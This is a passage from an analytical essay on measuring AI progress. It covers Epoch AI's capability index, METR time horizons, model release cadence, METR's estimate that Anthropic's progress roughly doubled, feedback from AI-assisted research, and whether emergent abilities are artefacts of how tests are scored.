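Errors of that size are likely. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 runs from 147.3 to 156.3, which overlaps heavily with o3's range of 144.4 to 153.0. GPT-4's range ends at 133.4, so the larger gap, between GPT-4 and GPT-5, is not in doubt. Rankings at the top can reverse. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, but in Epoch AI's later table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0.

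To measure how fast AI is improving, a fair default is to compare a release with the model that held the record a year earlier. This keeps the interval the same however often companies release models and whatever they call them. In August 2024, a year before GPT-5, the record holder was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 20 points lower than GPT-5.

For someone deciding whether to switch models, the right predecessor is the model they use now. Someone who had used only GPT-4o, whose November 2024 version scored 129.3, could gain about 21 points from GPT-5, while someone already using o3 could gain about three. In practice, the GPT-4o user would often have gained less, because Epoch AI tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and ChatGPT sends easy questions to a faster model.

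Epoch AI also compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3, and found dramatic improvements both times. Because most of the older benchmarks had become too easy, it used different ones for the two periods and tried to choose those that each period's earlier model had struggled with. This left plenty of room for improvement in both periods, which weakens the result as evidence against a slowdown.

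The ECI data partly support Newport. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about 18 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate, yet it scored 137.6, five points below o1. GPT-5 scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5 with perhaps a fifth of the computing power, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Newport seems to have been right that gains no longer came mainly from larger training runs. But the newer methods brought large gains on the ECI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 11.3 points more than GPT-5.

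Newport could reply that benchmarks were never his concern. He quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said he didn't hear many companies describe the 2025 models as a lot more useful than those of 2024. That complaint is about what companies do with the models, which no benchmark index measures.

### How often new models appear

Frequent releases make each step smaller even if progress is just as fast. If a company's models improve by 10 points a year, each release gains 10 points when releases are annual and 1.3 points when they come every seven weeks. GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days, but the models that have held it since then have kept it for a median of about seven weeks. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto imagines the industry reaching daily releases around 2029. Nobody would notice much difference from one day to the next, but his best guess is that capability would still multiply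 two to three times a year.

Ethan Mollick (2026), a business professor who writes about AI, wrote in June that if AI can help improve AI, even in a very limited way, companies should be releasing models and products more often. This appeared to him to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked his claim by counting major releases since the start of 2023. It found that Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. The table shows these counts beside those from LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, an automated list that covers a later period and also counts minor variants.

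| Developer | Major releases, 2023 to June 2026 (SwiftAlerts) | Major releases in the last four quarters of that period (SwiftAlerts) | All releases in 180 days (LMMarketCap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 32 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Anthropic ranks first under one rule and third under the other. SwiftAlerts' rule is more sensible for Mollick's purpose, but the numbers are so small that one disputed release matters. Google's four releases, most of them in a late burst, are only one fewer than OpenAI's five. SwiftAlerts excludes "point releases" but counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also counts no frontier release from Meta after April 2025, although Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, which Epoch AI scores at 154.6, close to the 155.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

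The check therefore gives Mollick some support on Anthropic and OpenAI, and less on other companies. It can't show why the two companies sped up. SwiftAlerts suggests that each new model helps a company's engineers write the tools for training the next one, but accepts that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. A company could also double its count by splitting one planned release into two.

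Counting only substantial improvements avoids some of this. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026) describes an earlier timeline by Mollick, which included only models that beat their predecessors by at least three points on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That timeline also showed OpenAI and Anthropic accelerating. But the result still depends on which predecessor the rule uses. If it compares each model with the one just before it, a company that released a model two points better every month would never appear on the timeline, despite gaining 24 points in a year.

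New ECI records are a stricter measure, because a model has to beat every competitor as well as its maker's last release. By Epoch AI's scores, models broke the record on six or seven dates in 2024, about as many in 2025, and about three in the first half of 2026. By this measure, the faster release schedules have not yet made frontier advances more frequent.

### Models the public cannot compare

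Companies may also have better models than the ones they sell. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partner organisations had already been using it to find and fix security flaws. The same month, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public as an intermediate step between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored only 0.8 points higher on the ECI than Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier.

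Anthropic's public releases show a lull and then a surge, partly because of its decisions about what to release and when. Judging by those releases alone, its progress seemed to have almost stalled before June. That month it launched Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use. Fable 5 scored 4.7 points more than Opus 4.7, which had been released less than eight weeks earlier.

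Outsiders can rarely correct for this. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic didn't release it publicly. Epoch AI's table includes an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. The main exceptions occur when a company lets an evaluator such as METR examine its internal models.

Using announcement dates instead of release dates can make the interval between two models look too short. OpenAI announced o1 on 5 December 2024 and o3 on 20 December, so o3's lead of 4.4 points seems to have taken 15 days. But customers got access to the two models through OpenAI's API four months apart. The score belongs to the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, so using the 15-day interval may also credit the December version with later work. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of date for both models.

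### Who gains from each description

Developers have financial reasons to call a release a leap. ITPro notes that many of them depend on regular funding rounds, which exciting announcements help to sustain. At the GPT-5 briefing, Altman said that he saw gains of "orders of magnitude" ahead, which helps to justify his other claim, that OpenAI would have to invest in computing power at an eye-watering rate. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who says that companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profits shrink. They therefore have little time to persuade customers that a new model is worth paying for.

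Other people benefit when a release seems routine. Marcus had predicted for years that GPT-5 would disappoint, and a modest upgrade made him look right. Businesses that build products on someone else's model would rather their customers didn't think about the model. ITPro, which writes for people who buy and manage business software, expects its readers to eventually forget about models and update them like any other program. Model developers may sometimes prefer modest language too. Before people could compare GPT-4.5 with its rivals, Altman warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks", which made a middling result easier to accept.

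An interested party can make a release look like a larger or smaller advance by choosing which predecessor to compare it with, even if every score is accurate. OpenAI could accurately have advertised GPT-5 as 24 points better than GPT-4, and a competitor could have dismissed it, also accurately, as two points better than o3-pro. Neither figure accounts for the time between releases, which was 29 months for GPT-4 and 58 days for o3-pro.

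## Checking for a jump or a change of rate

To judge a release's gain over the record holder of a year earlier, one has to know how much improvement to expect from the old trend over that year, and whether later releases kept up the new pace. Both questions need a scale that covers models released years apart, and the ECI and METR's time horizon are attempts to provide one.

### How the ECI joins different tests

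No single benchmark covers the whole period since GPT-4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links different benchmarks through the models they have in common. If several models took both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Models that took only one of the two can then go on the same scale. The paper describes the method behind the ECI and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

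The method assumes that a score depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts these values for every model and benchmark until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible.

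Suppose the first model in a series has a capability equal to a benchmark's difficulty, and each release improves by 0.2 units. If the benchmark has an α of 5, the first five models would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gain in score shrinks from 23 percentage points to three even though capability rises steadily, so someone who looked only at this benchmark would report a slowdown. The ECI can correct for this effect if the models also take harder tests.

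The size of a unit is arbitrary. The paper puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and Epoch AI fixes the same two models at 130 and 150 points, so one of the paper's units is worth about 24 ECI points. The paper finds that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 ECI points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 16 points. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method didn't force the results to fall on a fairly straight line.

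The ECI scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a score of 130. A five-point gain may also matter more in some parts of the scale than in others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, an ECI chart does not directly show the size of a jump in ability. Converting points into years of progress helps, but the result still depends on the scale used to measure the earlier trend.

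A single number also hides differences between companies. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A company that concentrated on programming could therefore make a jump in programming ability that barely changed its ECI score.

Models' ECI scores predict their METR time horizons fairly well, and by the paper's formula the horizon doubles with about every 4.5 points. A straight line on an ECI chart therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete, so a commentator who calls progress steady and another who calls it exponential may be looking at the same models.

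### How big a jump was o1?

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 in December, the ECI record rose 12.7 points in 0.46 years, from 130.0 to 142.7. AI Impacts' formula converts this gain into years by dividing it by the earlier rate and subtracting the time that passed. The result depends heavily on which earlier rate is used.

| Earlier rate, points a year | Where the rate comes from | Progress in o1, at that rate | Size of the jump |
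|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 8 | Epoch AI's trend before April 2024 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 15 | Epoch AI's trend after April 2024 | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

The lowest rate has the advantage of covering the 15 months just before the jump, but it rests on two models that are only 4.2 points apart, and the uncertainty range for GPT-4 reaches 7.6 points above its central score. It also starts from an unusually strong model, which then held the record for almost a year. The highest rate is partly based on o1 itself, so using it assumes that the faster pace had already begun, which is the point in dispute.

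Eight points a year is the most defensible baseline, and by that measure o1 arrived about a year early. That would have mattered to anyone who planned for the models of late 2024 by extending the old trend, but it is far less than the ten years AI Impacts required to list a discontinuity.

### A jump followed by a faster trend

If o1 had been a one-off jump, the record should then have returned to its old pace of eight points a year and reached about 154 by April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, released that month, scored 161.3. The record had risen 13 to 14 points a year since o1, so it did not return to its old pace.

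Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That date comes from fitting two straight lines to the data, so it doesn't necessarily mark a particular event. The records set in April, May and June 2024 were ordinary, and the first large gain came with o1-mini in September. If the two lines have to meet, they can't reproduce a sudden jump, and the steeper line will tend to start some months before it.

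Epoch AI also compared several shapes of curve on four measures of progress. Three of the measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The curve that did best across these three used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On this account, o1 was both a jump and the start of a change of rate.

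The fit shows that reasoning models improved faster, but it is weaker evidence of why. Training on reasoning is a plausible cause, though companies changed other things in the same period. Epoch AI also says that several other accelerating curves fit each measure well, so it can't determine a precise growth rate. A curve that bends gradually upwards and a line with a sharp corner can look similar over three years, but they lead to different forecasts because the curve would keep bending.

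### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) uses METR's timings of skilled people to fit a curve for each model, relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person needs. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

METR reports in its summary of the study (2025) that the time a person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR suggests that agents struggle less with any single step than with stringing many steps together. This is the main reason for treating task length as a kind of difficulty.

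The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A curve of METR's kind through those two points implies that the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The 50% figure was a record when METR published it, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. Whether someone saw Opus 4.5 as a clear advance or no advance could therefore depend on how often they needed it to be right.

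The estimated speed of the trend depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Over two years, the slowest rate would multiply the horizon by 13 and the fastest by almost 300. The doubling time is shorter for each later starting date, which is evidence that progress sped up.

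*METR Time Horizons* considers whether the faster pace might be temporary. Companies may have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning or the amount of computing models do on each task, and neither can grow that fast for long. But even if the doubling time went back to seven months after two years at 3.5 months, horizons would stay about ten times longer than on the old trend, which equals a lead of two years. On a chart drawn in 2035 with one point every few years, this might look like a two-year jump, even though people at the time experienced it as a change of rate.

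### Where the measure runs out

The confidence intervals around recent horizons are too wide to show whether one release was a jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too conservative.

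The Opus 4.6 result is consistent with either a sharp acceleration or an ordinary release. The central estimate rose from 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out 2.5 months later. That implies a doubling every two months or less. At a doubling time of four months, Opus 4.6 should have reached about 7.4 hours, which is well inside the interval around its estimate.

Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had estimated the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 also succeeded on most of the suite, so there was little room to show that another model was better. METR later said that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks, and reported only "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Near that ceiling, a model with twice its predecessor's ability might get the same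 result as one with five times its predecessor's ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

Other critics object more to what people conclude from the chart. Its tasks come mainly from software work, yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople reposting it with the claim that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that readers took the study to confirm that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study showed little about AGI, and that what it did show counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

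METR accepts much of this. In its 2025 summary, it noted that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the trend related to real-world effects. In January 2026 it published a note by Thomas Kwa, a co-author of the study, on the measure's limitations and how people had misread it. The trend still holds for METR's tasks, but a 12-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can do a day and a half of somebody's job.

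### Anthropic's growth rate

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside check so far on whether Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. Its researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

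METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Zvi quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

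A high total for one year doesn't show whether the rate changed or progress jumped once. An ordinary year plus one jump worth 0.9 years of progress would also add up to 1.9. A jump seemed possible in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be ahead of the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed explanations that didn't involve a lasting change. The result might have been a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might only have caught up. Or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring later progress forward without making the gain repeatable.

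Anthropic's unreleased models help to choose between these. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Zvi thinks these models undermine the argument that there was a step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, because the scores kept climbing quickly after the step. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against one of Todd's explanations.

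The figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR says the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of the acceleration a measurement error, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's team also had some internal disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

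Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

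Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to Zvi, Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

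These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, whereas METR's 1.9 covers everything that made the scores grow faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, still less than a doubling. But a reader of the public document could not have known how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

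### Tasks from inside the companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that any of these benchmark trends describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converts ECI scores into time horizons, much as Ho and colleagues did, and compares them with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how agents perform on internal research tasks. At 80% success, the converted horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

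Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. His explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and such tasks are tidier than real work.

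OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

Both descriptions can be right about the same figures. A rough calculation treats the tasks as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fits the kind of curve METR uses to each month's pair of success rates.

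| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, though from a much lower level. The 80% horizon hardly moved. These are rough estimates because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported here, but the 80% figure is close to the one Naam uses. On this reading, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. Progress has been rapid for people who want an occasional success on a long task and can discard the failures, but there has been very little for people who need to hand over work without checking it.

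Naam lists three objections from critics: the ECI may be the wrong measure for this purpose, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The point about impossible tasks weakens his 80% figures the most. An agent may fail because nobody gave it access to a file, or because the idea it was testing was wrong. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a quarter are impossible, no agent can reach 80%, and the 80% horizon would stay short even as ability rose. Impossible tasks would not explain every failure, since some kinds of work are plainly harder for OpenAI's agents than others. They managed 79% on monitoring training runs but only 25% on writing code for the systems that run its models.

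The objection to the ECI also has some merit. A converted horizon of 26.7 hours is beyond the range where METR trusted its own measurements, so part of the gap may come from extrapolating a formula too far. Nobody outside Anthropic can assess whether the company is far ahead. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

On 20 November, the day before Naam's article, METR moved closer to his position with an update to its evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the update. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It also added tasks that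 call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The update explains much of the difference between METR's Anthropic report and Naam's article. METR's claim that the pace has doubled applies to well-specified tasks, where a program can check the answer and developers can use reinforcement learning to improve performance. The choice of a research direction can't be checked as quickly. A company could be moving twice as fast on the first kind of work and much more slowly on the second, and a single growth rate for "AI" would then mislead people about both.

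### When AI speeds up AI research

All the changes of rate so far could have come from people finding a better method. AI models themselves could cause the next one, by helping researchers build better models, which would then help more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models this feedback would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

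The loop can start without a jump. Suppose progress comes in equal steps, the first of which takes 12 months. Each step makes AI a better assistant and speeds up research by 25%. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each step may also take more work than the last. The time for a step is the time for the previous one, multiplied by the factor by which the work grew and divided by 1.25 for the faster research.

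| Step | Difficulty constant | Difficulty up 25% per step | Difficulty up 40% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 21.1 |

In the first column, the sixth step arrives three times as fast as the first, but every step is the same size, so comparing each release with the one before it would show nothing unusual. In the second column, AI helps just as much, but only enough to keep progress from slowing down. In the third, progress slows despite the help. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore can't show that progress will accelerate unless we also know how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

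The parts of research that AI can't do may also slow progress, and they limit the overall pace more as AI takes over the rest. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Experiments also need computing power, which better code doesn't supply.

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps comes from people's impressions or from counts of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argued that the figure still implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good as the old and standard economic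 assumptions hold. Others at METR disagreed.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median answers were that AI made people three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, that means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, or about 1.7 times as much per person.

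A controlled experiment would provide better evidence, but has become hard to run. In a February 2026 update on its study of software developers, METR reported that more of them were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the study probably underestimates the benefit. METR thought AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

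A large gain in individual productivity can lead to a much smaller gain in how fast models improve. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive, something else must have held the company to about twice its earlier pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a related argument about an earlier claim. Its author takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely, but would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were real.

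METR's assessment of Anthropic is still the best evidence that the loop has begun to work. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mainly by assisting people, with only some signs of a larger role for research that AI does alone. This supports METR's criticism, in its May 2026 review, that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

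METR also looked for obstacles that would stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and found no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident about this because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Zvi concludes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI will be able to improve itself fully in less than a year. This conclusion relies on the first column of the table, and the published evidence can't yet rule out the second.

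Later measurements should help show whether AI assistance raised Anthropic's pace once or keeps raising it. If it had doubled the pace once, Anthropic's scores would follow a steeper straight line, and METR would find the same ratio to the old rate next year. If there were a feedback loop, with each gain in pace leading to further gains, the ratio would keep rising. Zvi notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the ratio at about 1.7, before the latest internal models raised it to 1.9. That increase is consistent with a feedback loop, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

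## Telling a jump in skill from a jump in the score

The growth rates in the last section all come from test scores. A score can jump because a model has gained a skill or because of how the test turns answers into marks. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly over models that are now very old, but their checks work on new models too.

### Prediction error falls smoothly

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% means a loss of 0.11.

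Scaling laws describe how the average loss falls as models get larger and train for longer. The loss usually follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size multiplies it by the same fraction. Suppose the fraction is four-fifths and the smallest model has a loss of 1.0. Three successive tenfold increases then lower the loss to 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, and raise the probability that a model typically gives to the right token from 37% to 45%, 53% and 60%. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million.

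The update view fits the loss very well. A developer can train a few small models, extend the trend and predict the loss of a much larger one. But the loss is an average over every kind of text, so no one can tell from a fall of a few hundredths whether the model has learned to add.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei and colleagues studied tasks where this kind of prediction failed. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Scores on these tasks stay close to random guessing until the models reach a certain scale, and then they climb.

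"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Many examples, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, came from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

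Arithmetic provides some of the clearest curves. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives scores for eight model sizes, and this table includes six of them. Each prompt contained some solved examples before the question.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 2.9% |
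| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Someone who had seen only the scores of the four smallest of these models might have predicted that the 13-billion-parameter model would score about 15% on addition. It scored almost four times that.

Wei and colleagues thought abilities were most likely to emerge next on tasks that the largest models still couldn't do, such as hard mathematics. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have therefore gained an ability of this kind, but the result doesn't show whether they gained it suddenly.

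The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat guessing on the same test without the design changes they had suggested, which looks like a threshold in size. But a PaLM with only 62 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had failed. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

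The method can matter even more than the data. In their list, GPT-3 needs 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers when it has to answer straight away. Other researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps, and this began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, more than 4,000 times fewer. The prompt can also make a large difference. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the full-sized model got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt and 80% with them. The size at which an ability emerges therefore depends on how a model is trained and prompted, and a better method can lower it.

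### When a test gives no credit for being close

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model passes only if all ten are right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance of passing is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
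| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80%, the model improves a great deal, but the share of tasks it finishes barely changes. A rise from 90% to 99% adds less than one correct step per task but increases the share of finished tasks by 55 percentage points.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a jump in the score can come from how a test is scored rather than from a jump in skill. It starts from a scaling law in which the probability *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly. If an answer has *L* tokens and all of them must be right, the score is roughly *p* to the power *L*, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply when *L* is large. If the test instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number is roughly *L* × (1 − *p*), which falls steadily as *p* rises.

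Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way, since each question involves only one choice. With two options, a model goes from no marks to full marks when the probability it gives the right one rises from 49% to 51%. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth, would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24.

The three researchers tested their explanation on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to rise suddenly with model size when they gave credit only for exact answers. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. Earlier scores of zero had come partly from tests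 too short to detect a very low success rate.

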